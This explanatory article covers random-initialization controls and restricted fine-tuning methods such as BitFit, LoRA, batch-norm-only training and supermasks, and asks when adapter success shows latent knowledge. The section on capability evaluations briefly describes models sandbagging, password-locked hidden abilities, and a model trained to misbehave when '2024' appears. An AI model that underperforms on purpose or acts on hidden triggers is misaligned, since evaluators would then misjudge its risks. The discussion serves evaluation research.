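# Random-Initialization Controls for Restricted Fine-Tuning: When Does an Adapter's Success Show That a Model Already Knew the Task?

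## What is a random-initialization control, and what is it meant to test?

A random-initialization control is a machine-learning experiment that researchers use after they train a small part of a neural network on a new task and find that the network does it well. The rest of that network was already trained on a large body of data. The researchers train the same small part in a network of the same design whose other weights are random, then compare the two scores. The second network has learned nothing beforehand, so its score shows how well the task can be learned by training the small part alone.

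A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and all the numbers that training can adjust, including the weights, are called parameters. Random initialization means setting the weights with a random number generator before training. At this stage, the network's outputs have no useful relation to the right answers, so its accuracy is at chance, the score expected from guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common answers and 50% with two. If one answer is much more common than the rest, always giving that answer scores higher than guessing, so that becomes the score to beat.

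Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights slightly to reduce its error on examples. Pretraining is a long, general first round of training, such as learning to predict missing words in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round on a particular task. Freezing a weight means keeping it unchanged during training.

Restricted fine-tuning freezes nearly all of a model's weights. The frozen network is called the base, and whatever the method can still change is called the trained part. Engineers adopted these methods mainly to save money. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that a hundred fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, take about 35 terabytes as full copies but about 354 gigabytes as one shared base plus a hundred small files.

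### What the restricted methods train

Many networks contain normalization layers. For each feature x (an intermediate number the network computes) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, such a layer outputs γ · (x − μ)/σ + β, where γ is a learned scale and β a learned shift. One restricted method trains only γ and β, called the affine parameters, and freezes all the rest.

A closely related method trains only biases. Most layers compute Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a list of numbers added at the end. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) freezes every W in BERT, an early pretrained language model, and trains every b. The biases make up less than 0.1% of BERT's parameters, but BitFit also trains a new classification layer for each task, so it trains somewhat more than the biases alone.

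In masking, training picks a 0 or a 1 for each weight and multiplies the weight by it, which removes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. A supermask is a mask that lets a network with untrained weights perform a task.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W₀, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and training changes only these two. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix holds 589,824 weights. At rank 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so together they hold 12,288 weights, about 2% of the original. At this rank, BA can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues initialize B to zero, which makes BA zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training starts.

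The remaining methods work at the input. A language model first looks up each word or piece of a word in a table, which gives a list of numbers called an embedding. A restricted method can train only this table. A soft prompt leaves the table unchanged and places a few trained vectors, which need not correspond to real words, before the text. In a model that uses 768 numbers per embedding, twenty of these vectors contain 15,360 trained numbers in total.

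"Adapter" originally meant a small trained layer inserted between frozen ones. Researchers now also use the word for LoRA matrices, and often loosely for any small trained part.

### From a small change to a claim about knowledge

When fine-tuning changes so little of a network and the network then solves the task, one could argue that it must already have known how to do the task. On this view, fine-tuning only unlocked an existing ability.

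Ben-Zaken and colleagues took their results to support the view that fine-tuning is mainly about "exposing knowledge induced by language-modeling training" rather than learning. Hu and colleagues suggested, more cautiously, that the LoRA update "potentially amplifies" features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasize much. More recently, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* treated each trained parameter as a way to access knowledge the model already has, and proposed that the number of parameters needed might show whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or created it.

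Yet a base with no knowledge can also do well. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the scales and shifts of image classifiers with random weights, and the deepest network reached 82% accuracy on a ten-class task where guessing gets 10%. Ben-Zaken and colleagues cite this paper but ran BitFit only on pretrained bases. To check whether biases were special, they also trained an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. That control is useful, but it can't test whether fine-tuning exposes knowledge already in the base, because it changes only which parameters are trained and keeps the same base.

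The two possibilities are usually called elicitation and teaching. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) describe elicitation as surfacing structure that a model already contains but that is hard to reach, and teaching as adding predictive structure that the model lacked. The structure that elicitation surfaces is latent knowledge. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, because the model fails the task either way. The model may also succeed either way after fine-tuning, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show which one occurred.

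Their own proposal is to count the information that training absorbs. For each new training example, take the model's loss on the label at that point and subtract the finished model's average loss. The sum over all examples is the excess description length. Suppose the labels are yes or no, the loss starts at one bit per label, and the finished model is nearly perfect. A model that starts predicting correctly after ten examples then absorbs about 10 bits, and one that needs five hundred absorbs about 500. The first case looks more like elicitation, but a very simple rule takes few bits to teach from scratch, so a small total can't by itself show that the model already knew the rule.

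### Where the claim carries weight

Developers test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, and these tests depend on the distinction. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk once in use. Asking the model to do the dangerous task may give too low a figure, because the prompt may be poor or the model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). So evaluators also fine-tune the model on the task, and they may train any part of it, including a soft prompt.

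*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get such answers. A prompt that supplies the skill doesn't count as reasonable. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A trained part raises the same worry, because its twelve thousand adjustable numbers could either draw out a skill the model already had, like the instruction, or supply the skill, like the dictionary.

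Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with abilities they had hidden behind a password, so they knew which abilities the models had. They note that in earlier work, where fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning uncovered a hidden ability or restored one that had been removed. Redwood Research raises the similar problem that a model trained directly on a narrow trick may just learn the trick. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Using different tasks for training and testing helps, but a model might then sandbag only on the test tasks.

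For some risks the distinction matters less, because somebody who holds a model's weights and can fine-tune them may end up with the dangerous ability whether it was latent or not. But Donoway and colleagues say the distinction still matters because a latent ability may need very little data and computing power to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with few resources.

Research on supervising very capable models relies on elicitation more openly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the prospect that people will one day have to train models whose work they can't reliably check. As a stand-in, they let a small model supervise a large one. First they fine-tune the small model on correct labels and record its accuracy, the weak performance. Then they fine-tune the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. Finally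 they fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 75% after learning from the supervisor, the result is 0.5. If the large model only copied its supervisor, the result would be 0.

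Burns and colleagues hope the strong model will do more than copy its weak supervisor, because the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". As in the argument about adapters, the training is considered too poor to supply the skill, so the skill must have come from the base model. Here the limitation is bad labels rather than few parameters. The argument has a similar weakness, since a model can outperform its supervisor without prior knowledge if the supervisor's errors are scattered enough to average out. Burns and colleagues stress, however, that their supervisors' errors depend on the example and are harder to overcome than evenly spread noise. They intuitively describe the strong ceiling as "everything the strong model knows", but it is measured after training on correct labels, which can teach as well as elicit.

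### The control and its three outcomes

In a random-initialization control for an adapter, the experimenter builds a second network with the same architecture as the pretrained base, leaves its weights at random values, and fits the same kind of adapter to it on the same data, keeping everything else the same. The experimenter then measures the gap, which is the score on the pretrained base minus the score on the random base.

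"Matched" here means that the two bases are trained under the same conditions. Both should get the same restricted method, the same examples, the same amount of training and the same effort spent tuning settings such as the learning rate, which governs how large each training step is. Reusing a learning rate tuned on the pretrained base would handicap the random one and inflate the gap between their scores. Anything trained alongside the adapter, like BitFit's classification layer, has to be included with both bases. A single random base is also only one draw from many possible ones, and *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that read brain recordings, gives this caution about its own comparisons.

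Suppose an adapter on a pretrained base answers 90% of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions correctly, and the same adapter on a randomly initialized base gets 55%. Then the adapter could not have reached 90% alone, and it used something the base gained from pretraining. This result is necessary for a claim of latent knowledge but does not prove it, because pretraining may have contributed something much more general than knowledge of this particular task.

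Now suppose the adapter scores 90% on both the pretrained base and the random one. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The random base gives a rough idea of how likely success is without learned knowledge, and here that likelihood is already high, so success on the pretrained base gives little reason to think the knowledge was there. The pretrained base may still hold the knowledge even if the adapter doesn't need it, but finding out would take a different test, perhaps with a smaller trained part or fewer examples.

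The random base can also score higher than the pretrained one. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a case, on a task of storing random sequences, in which the random base was behind at first but moved ahead once each base had one extra trainable number to set the scale of its outputs. A negative gap may mean that pretraining left the base in a state that hinders the adapter. The adapter's success is then no stronger evidence of latent knowledge than it is when the scores are equal. The reversal also shows that the control's result can depend heavily on a detail of the set-up that has nothing to do with knowledge.

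## How well does a random network do when only its scales, shifts or biases are trained?

Researchers used random networks for practical tasks long before anyone used one as a control. Frankle and colleagues trace the idea to the perceptron of the early 1960s, which compared each input with a set of random patterns and learned only how much weight to give each comparison. In 2009 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that weighted sums of random features classify data nearly as well as the standard methods of the time. Reservoir computing applies the same idea to sequences by running a signal through a randomly connected recurrent network (one whose outputs feed back in as inputs) and training only the final weighted sum.

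All of these methods keep the random features fixed and train the last layer. Training only scales and shifts is nearly the opposite, because it adjusts each feature inside the network and can leave the last layer random.

### What a scale and a shift do to a random feature

Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, uses the normalization formula from before, with each feature's μ and σ computed over a batch of training examples:

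y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

The result usually goes into a ReLU, which outputs y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Much of what γ and β can do depends on this cut-off. If the normalized feature follows a bell curve, then with γ = 1 and β = 0 the ReLU lets through the upper half of the inputs. Raising β to 1 lets through about 84% of them, and lowering it to −2 lets through about 2%, so the feature responds only to rare inputs. A negative γ flips the feature, so it responds to inputs the ReLU used to block. If γ and β are both 0, the feature is zero for every input, which effectively removes it from the network. If β is high enough, the ReLU never sets the feature to 0.

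The size of γ also matters in the next layer. That layer sums its input features using fixed random weights, so scaling a feature changes its contribution to all of those sums at once. Ordinary training can adjust a separate weight for every connection between features, whereas here only two parameters per feature can be trained.

Batch normalization also adapts a random network slightly to its inputs before γ and β are trained. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, show that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation moves the network's cut-off points toward the data, even when the weights are random. This step uses no labels, so the network can't learn the task from it.

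### Training only batch normalization

Frankle and colleagues mostly used ResNets, image classifiers with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it, which makes very deep networks trainable. They tested them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters, reaches 93.3% accuracy when all its parameters are trained. It reached 69.5% when they trained only the 8,300 scales and shifts (0.48% of the parameters) and kept every weight, including those in the output layer, at its random starting value.

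Deeper and wider networks did better. A 14-layer ResNet scored 48%, the 866-layer one scored 82%, and making the 14-layer network 32 times wider raised its score to 73%. More depth or width provides more random features to choose from but also more scales and shifts to train, so a fairer comparison of depth and width keeps the number of scales and shifts roughly equal. The 434-layer network, with 32,500 of them, scored 7 percentage points higher than the widest 14-layer network, with 35,800. Each doubling of the number of trained scales and shifts added a roughly constant number of points, and that number was 18% larger for depth than for width. The gains had started to level off at 866 layers.

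ImageNet is much harder, with a thousand classes. Frankle and colleagues mainly report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing would score about 0.5%. With only the scales and shifts trained, ResNet-50 reached 17% and ResNet-200 reached 32%. A frozen random output layer might struggle to tell a thousand classes apart, so they also trained that layer together with the scales and shifts, and the best result rose to 57%. Training only the output layer of ResNet-200 gave 2.7%, even though that layer has about two million weights, or 3% of the network.

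These accuracies are dated, and they were unimpressive even in 2020. Frankle and colleagues wanted to isolate what scales and shifts contribute, and they used standard training settings without searching for ones that suit a random base. Starting every scale and shift at 1 let more of each feature through the ReLU and raised ResNet-866 to 84% and ResNet-200 to 37%, though it made some fully trained networks worse. The effect of training only scales and shifts doesn't depend on shortcut connections, since VGG networks, which have none, reached between 57% and 61% on CIFAR-10.

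### Position matters more than number

ResNet-866 has about 65,000 scales and shifts, more than a third as many parameters as the whole of ResNet-14. To test whether the same number of other parameters would do as well, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel (one feature computed at every position in the image) instead of its scale γ and shift β. The best accuracy fell to 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% top-5 on ImageNet.

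Matching the performance of trained scales and shifts on CIFAR-10 required training 8 random weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones, which is four to eight times as many parameters. A channel in these networks typically combines between 144 and 576 weighted inputs, so changing two weights has little effect on the feature, whereas a scale can remove the feature, reverse it or make it dominate. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to what training them can do, and anyone who claims that a network must have known a task because so few parameters changed needs to say which parameters they were.

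Frankle and colleagues also compared the random networks with small, fully trained ResNets that had the same number of trained parameters. The small ResNets did better, by at most 5 to 10 points, so learning features is still the better use of a fixed number of trained parameters.

The trained values give some idea of how the random networks succeed. In ResNet-110, 27% of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% when all parameters were trained. In ResNet-101 on ImageNet, it was 33% compared with 5%. To test whether these small scales still mattered, Frankle and colleagues set them all to exactly zero, and accuracy didn't change. Between 24% and 38% of the features could be disabled this way, depending on the network. Only the usual mild penalty on large parameters encouraged small scales during training.

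Another quarter or so of the scales in ResNet-110 were negative, compared with about 5% under full training. Training thus seems to drop some of the random features, reverse others and weight the rest. A supermask also drops parts of a random network, but it drops single weights rather than whole features.

### Two earlier experiments

Two groups tried this in 2018. One of them, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), froze different portions of image classifiers at random values in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, and in one test trained only the batch-normalization parameters. A DenseNet (a design in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) reached 60.85% on CIFAR-10, and a wide ResNet reached 30.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they reached 16.06% and 3.76%. These networks were trained for only ten epochs, or passes through the data. Frankle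 and colleagues trained for 160 epochs and reached 80% and 70% with similar numbers of trained parameters, though in different networks. The ten-epoch results therefore badly underestimate what a random base can do.

*K for the Price of 1* (Mudrarkarta, Sandler and colleagues, 2018) reuses one network for many tasks by giving each task its own small "patch" of scales and biases. A side experiment applies the method to random weights, which provides an early random-initialization control. It compares random and pretrained versions of MobileNetV2, a small image network, on ImageNet. The pretrained weights came from a model that finds objects in photographs. The table gives accuracy with one guess per image.

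| Trained part | Trained parameters | Random base | Pretrained base | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales and biases | 34,000 | 2.3% | 6.4% | 4.1 |
| Last layer | 1.31 million | 0% | 29.2% | 29.2 |
| Both | 1.35 million | 20% | 47.8% | 27.8 |

The two bases are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 4 to 29 points. The gap evidently depends on both the base and the trained part, so it doesn't measure how much the base had already learned. The gap in the first row is small partly because both networks had to distinguish a thousand classes through a frozen random last layer. These results come from a single architecture, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight.

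Mudrarkarta and colleagues also explain why training the last layer alone does so badly. A network can "fold" its input, meaning that it gives quite different inputs the same features. The last layer only takes a weighted sum of those features, so it can't separate the inputs again, but a change to an earlier layer can. In a toy network with four layers and a single input number, they lowered one bias and counted the separate intervals of input that produced outputs between 0.2 and 0.4. The count fell one at a time from four to zero.

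### Biases alone

Frankle and colleagues left open how much of their result came from the scales and shifts and how much from the normalization step. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, removed both the normalization and the scales. Their basic network has one hidden layer and computes

y = A · ReLU(Bx + b)

where A and B are frozen random matrices and training changes only b.

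This network had 32,000 hidden units and was tested on seven tasks, each with ten classes of small grayscale images (handwritten characters in several scripts, and items of clothing). All seven tasks used the same random weights, but each had its own 32,000 trained biases. A fully trained network of the same size has about 25 million trained parameters. The bias-only network came close to it on most of the tasks and was significantly worse only on KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters. These tasks are easy by the standards of image recognition. Still, the same random weights worked for all seven without containing any information about them, and someone who saw only the biases change could easily have concluded that the weights already encoded the tasks.

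Williams and colleagues also prove that a wide enough random network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs if its biases are chosen well. For any error ε above zero and any failure probability δ, there is a width at which some choice of biases keeps the network within ε of the function with probability 1 − δ. The proof starts from the older result that a network whose parameters can all be chosen freely can approximate the function well enough. A wide enough random layer very probably contains a close copy of each unit in that network. Setting the biases of all the other units very low makes their ReLUs output zero, so only the copies affect the output.

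Williams and colleagues say that this argument requires widths orders of magnitude larger than their experiments needed. The theorem shows that a solution exists at some size but gives no useful estimate of that size. Trained networks show signs of the same mechanism, since units that were more active in a task tended to have higher biases for that task, but the strength of the correlation varied a lot.

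The random weights need a suitable scale. Williams and colleagues trained the biases of a random recurrent network to produce a van der Pol oscillation, a standard repeating wave. Training worked when the factor setting the size of the random recurrent weights was 1 or more, and failed when it was below 1. Fully trained networks with the same number of trained parameters were not sensitive to that factor.

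Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, also study a network with one hidden layer and explain what happens when only its biases are trained. For each input, they record which units are on or off as a string of ones and zeros called the activation code. A small change to a unit's bias changes the output by the same amount for every input that turns the unit on, and has no effect for the other inputs. As long as no unit switches, the output is therefore a fixed part plus a weighted sum of the ones and zeros in the code, and training the biases is ordinary linear regression on these codes.

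With fixed codes, the network can fit any labels for n training examples if and only if the n codes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least n hidden units. If a bias moves far enough to switch a unit on or off for some example, the codes change and training continues as a new regression problem.

In wide networks, few units switch on or off during training. The number that switch for a given input grows no faster than the square root of the width, so their share of the layer shrinks as the layer widens. A very wide bias-only network is therefore close to the random-feature methods of Rahimi and Recht, with on/off patterns as the features. Fitting arbitrary labels is only memorization. Training carries over to new examples because inputs with similar on/off patterns get similar updates, which helps if such inputs tend to have the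 same label.

### Rebuilding a whole network with scales and shifts

*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves a stronger theorem for scales and shifts. The target can be any ReLU network with l layers of width d whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. The random network has 2l layers, whose widths alternate between d² and d. With probability 1, some choice of scales and shifts makes the random network compute exactly the same function as the target for every input of length at most 1.

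Two random layers stand in for each target layer. Call their matrices W₁, which expands d numbers into d², and W₂, which brings them back to d. First, set the shifts after W₁ so high that every ReLU there stays on. The ReLUs then have no effect, and the shifts after W₂ can cancel the constant this adds. What is left is W₂ΓW₁x, where Γ is a diagonal matrix holding the d² scales γ₁, γ₂ and so on. This has to equal W\*x, where W\* is the target's weight matrix. For the entry in row i and column j, the requirement is

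Σₖ γₖ · (W₂)ᵢₖ · (W₁)ₖⱼ = W\*ᵢⱼ

The random weights are known numbers, so matching each entry gives a linear equation in the scales. There are d² entries and d² scales. Because the coefficients are random, the equations are linearly independent with probability 1, so the system has exactly one solution. Repeating this for every layer rebuilds the whole network.

For a target of width 64, the random network needs layers 4,096 units wide. A narrower network also works if it is deeper. With shortcut connections, the random network can be as narrow as the target if it uses about d + 1 layers for each target layer.

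The theorem shows that scales, if there are enough of them, are no worse than weights at storing a solution, and that the frozen weights need not contain any of that solution. It doesn't show that training a small part of a network is enough to reproduce a large network, because the random network has as many scales as the target has weights.

Burkholz (2024), in *Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs*, extends the result to convolutional networks (the kind used for images) and to most activation functions, and shows that depth can replace width without shortcut connections. Roughly, the total number of scales across several random layers must be at least the number of weights in the target layer. Burkholz also suggests that Frankle and colleagues saw so many features switched off because their layers were all of similar width, which made them too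 narrow to control every feature in the next layer. Switching off some of those features leaves fewer equations to satisfy and keeps uncontrolled random features out of later sums.

In theory, the number of trained parameters doesn't set a firm limit on what training can add. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, considers networks whose P parameters are all computed by a fixed linear rule from M adjustable numbers. For a broad class of continuous functions, the worst error can shrink toward zero as P grows, even if M stays at four. But Zhang designs the fixed part carefully instead of drawing it at random, and the adjustable numbers need unlimited precision because a single one may store a long string of binary digits. The result rules out a general argument from parameter counts, but we can infer little from it about any particular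 adapter because no real fine-tuning run works this way.

All of these theorems except Chaudhari and Moura's concern which settings exist, and training may not find them. To measure the difference, Burkholz first trained an ordinary convolutional network to 94.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then solved for the scales and shifts that would rebuild it inside a much wider random network. The rebuilt network scored 94.1%. Next, Burkholz built a random network wide enough to reproduce a somewhat larger target, which had reached 94.94%, and trained the scales and shifts in the usual way. The trained network scored 90.35%, well above the best result from 2020 but more than four points below what the same parameters could have achieved.

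In a control experiment, the random base's score is only a lower limit on what the trained part can do without learned knowledge. If the pretrained base scores higher, some of the gap may be because a pretrained network is easier to train.

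## How can a binary mask over random weights solve a task?

A supermask either keeps each random weight or sets it to zero. If a random layer computes Wx, the masked layer computes (W ⊙ M)x, where M is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

Supermasks came out of research on pruning, which shrinks trained networks by deleting weights. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks, deleted the smallest weights and reset the rest to their original random values. The resulting sparse networks could learn the task as well as the full ones, and Frankle and Carbin called them winning lottery tickets. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues measured how well such a network does before retraining. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an untrained network gets about 10% right, but the pruned and reset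 network got nearly 40%.

They then kept only the weights that were large at the end of training and had the same sign as at the start, which gave about 80%. Replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign gave up to 86%. These networks used only untrained weights, and training influenced them only through the mask, by determining which weights to keep.

### Training the mask directly

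Ordinary training adjusts values in small steps, but a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave every weight a real-valued score and trained the scores instead. In the forward pass, a rule turns the scores into ones and zeros, and the masked network processes a batch of examples. A small change in a score usually doesn't change the mask, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, the straight-through estimator ignores the rule during the backward pass and treats each score as if it multiplied its weight directly.

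Take a weight w that connects unit u to unit v. Let Z be the output of u, let g be the rate at which the loss rises as the input to v rises, and let α be the learning rate. The score s then changes as follows:

s ← s − α · g · w · Z

Suppose that w = −0.8, Z = 0.5, g = 2 and α = 0.1. Keeping the weight would lower the input to v by 0.4, which would reduce the loss. The update therefore uses w to raise the score by 0.08, but leaves w itself at −0.8. If the score was 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.50, the new score of 0.53 brings the weight back into the network.

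Zhou and colleagues turn each score into the probability of keeping a weight and sample a new mask at every training step. Their trained masks reached 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Enlarging the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones raised the best scores to 98.0% and 76.5%. Training the weights of the same networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%. The masks needed learning rates between 20 and 100, roughly 67,000 to 500,000 times the rates used for the weights. Anyone who had tried only the usual learning rates would have wrongly concluded that the random networks couldn't do the task.

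Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that sampling masks at random limited the method's performance. A large network will almost never sample the same mask twice, so the gradients are noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, uses no randomness after initialization. In each layer, it keeps the k% of weights with the highest scores and removes the rest. They also prove that when one weight replaces another, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the loss is smooth enough and the change is small. This is because a weight can only overtake another if its score rose more in the last step, and the rise in a score estimates how much the weight would reduce the loss.

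On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Keeping nearly all of them leaves the random network almost unchanged, and keeping very few leaves too small a network to do the task well. Ramanujan and colleagues also point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%, so training can search the most options there.

Sampled masks perform especially poorly when few weights can be kept. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) reports that sampled masks stopped being competitive on a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers once more than half the weights were removed. A method that avoids gradient estimators such as straight-through reached 75% accuracy with a quarter of the weights or fewer.

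### Matching a trained network on ImageNet

The best-known supermask result comes from ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of the weights in several random networks and trained only the scores, leaving the batch-normalization scales and shifts at 1 and 0. The table gives accuracy with one guess per image.

| Network | Total weights | Weights kept by the mask | Random weights, trained mask | Trained weights, no mask |
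|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | – | – | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 7.6 million | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 20.6 million | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The masked Wide ResNet-50 matched a trained ResNet-34 with slightly fewer weights. However, it had to start with more than three times as many, and it scored almost five points lower than the same wide network with trained weights. Its score was still far higher than the one Frankle and colleagues got on the same dataset by training scales and shifts.

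Width helped in the smaller CIFAR-10 networks too. When Ramanujan and colleagues made a six-layer convolutional network wide enough, a mask that kept half its random weights did as well as full training. Widening the network also helped when the mask kept a fixed number of weights, so part of the benefit comes from having more weights to choose from.

The distribution of the random weights also affects accuracy. For the results in the table, every weight in a layer had the same size and a random sign. Drawing the weights from a bell curve with the same variance lowered the Wide ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.3% to 68.0%. Neither kind of weight contains any information about photographs, so the choice of random distribution alone can change accuracy by five points.

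### Masks that can flip signs

*Signing the Supermask* (Koster, Grothe and Rettinger, 2022) lets each mask entry be −1, 0 or 1, so training can also flip a weight's sign. In the convolutional networks without shortcut connections, a score of 0.01 or more keeps the weight, a score of −0.01 or less flips its sign, and anything in between removes it. Because the thresholds are fixed, training also determines how many weights remain.

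With a signed mask, an eight-layer convolutional network kept only 1.2% of its weights and scored 80.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.2% for the same network with trained weights. A two-layer network kept 0.6% and scored 68.4%, compared with 68.8%. The trained networks were a fairly weak baseline because they were prone to overfitting (learning the training images too specifically). Koster and colleagues stopped training early to limit this, but left out dropout and batch normalization. On ResNets, signed masks did worse than trained weights. ResNet-20 scored 81.7% with a mask and 84.9% with trained weights, and on CIFAR-100 a masked ResNet-110 scored 46.4%, compared with 62.7%. These ResNets are much smaller than the other networks, so the mask has fewer weights to choose from.

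Koster and colleagues reproduced the results of Zhou and colleagues but not those of Ramanujan and colleagues for edge-popup. In their experiments, edge-popup reached lower accuracy than reported and took several times as long to train. Its exact CIFAR-10 figures are therefore uncertain, though several other groups have since used the algorithm successfully.

With signed masks, it is also unusually clear that the solution comes from the mask. Koster and colleagues give every weight in a layer the same magnitude, c, and a random sign. The mask can remove a weight or reverse its sign, so training can set each weight to −c, 0 or c whatever its initial sign, and a different random draw would allow exactly the same set of networks. The base supplies only the architecture and the value of c for each layer, so whatever distinguishes a network that recognizes digits from one that recognizes clothing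 comes from the mask. In one trained MNIST network, the first layer's mask had cut off the pixels that are normally blank and kept those where the digits appear.

### Masks in a random transformer

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, can be masked in the same way. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested this on translation between German and English. They generated random weights for one layer and reused them in every layer, with a different mask each time. This worked about as well as drawing new random weights for each layer.

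BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100. With half the weights kept, the masked networks scored 29.45 on a smaller dataset (IWSLT14), about 85% of the 34.66 that fully trained transformers scored. On a larger dataset (WMT14), the masked networks scored 17.29, about 63% of the trained transformers' 27.51.

The paper's abstract also gives higher figures, 98% and 92%, but these come from networks that were twice as wide and used embeddings from trained translation models. Those embeddings already contain information about words, so the base was no longer fully random. At the original width, the trained embeddings raised the scores to 30.95 and 20.35. A random-initialization control that reused trained embeddings would give the base some of the knowledge it is supposed to lack.

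### Why a good mask exists

Ramanujan and colleagues argue informally that if a random subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and a network contains S independent subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is (1 − q)^S. S grows so fast with width that this chance soon becomes negligible. This isn't a proof, because subnetworks of one network share weights and so aren't independent.

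*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that a wide enough random ReLU network, with twice as many layers as a target network, very probably contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. This is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, where "strong" means that the subnetwork needs no further training. For each weight in the target, the mask keeps a random connection with nearly the same value. Such matches are rare, so the random network has to be enormous.

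Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, found a much cheaper way, which is to add several random weights together. Suppose the target contains a weight of 0.37, and the random network offers these eight numbers between −1 and 1:

0.612, −0.483, 0.907, −0.174, 0.291, −0.836, 0.148, −0.506

The closest single number is 0.291, which is off by 0.079. With n random numbers, the closest one is typically off by about 1/n, so getting within 0.001 would take about a thousand numbers.

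Suppose one input feeds eight hidden units through these eight weights, and the output is the sum of the units. If we ignore the ReLU for now, the input's total effect on the output is the sum of the weights the mask keeps, so we need to find a subset that adds up to 0.37.

| Numbers available | Possible subsets | Best sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 4 | 0.129 | 0.241 |
| First 4 | 16 | 0.424 | 0.054 |
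| First 6 | 64 | 0.362 | 0.008 |
| All 8 | 256 | 0.371 | 0.001 |

The best subset of the eight numbers gives 0.612 − 0.174 + 0.291 + 0.148 − 0.506 = 0.371. This is a little closer than usual, since the best subset of eight random numbers is typically within about 0.01 of the target. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the typical error. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes a number of random weights proportional to log(1/ε), whereas picking the single best weight takes about 1/ε.

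George Lueker proved a precise version in 1998. If n is at least C · log(2/min(ε, δ)) for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 has a subset whose sum is within ε of it. The same random numbers work for all these targets, and only the choice of subset changes.

Pensia and colleagues put the ReLU back using the identity wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx). One group of random units handles positive inputs and another handles negative ones. The output connections are also random, so each number to be added is the product of two random weights. Lueker's result still holds for these products. The construction therefore uses two random layers for each layer of the target.

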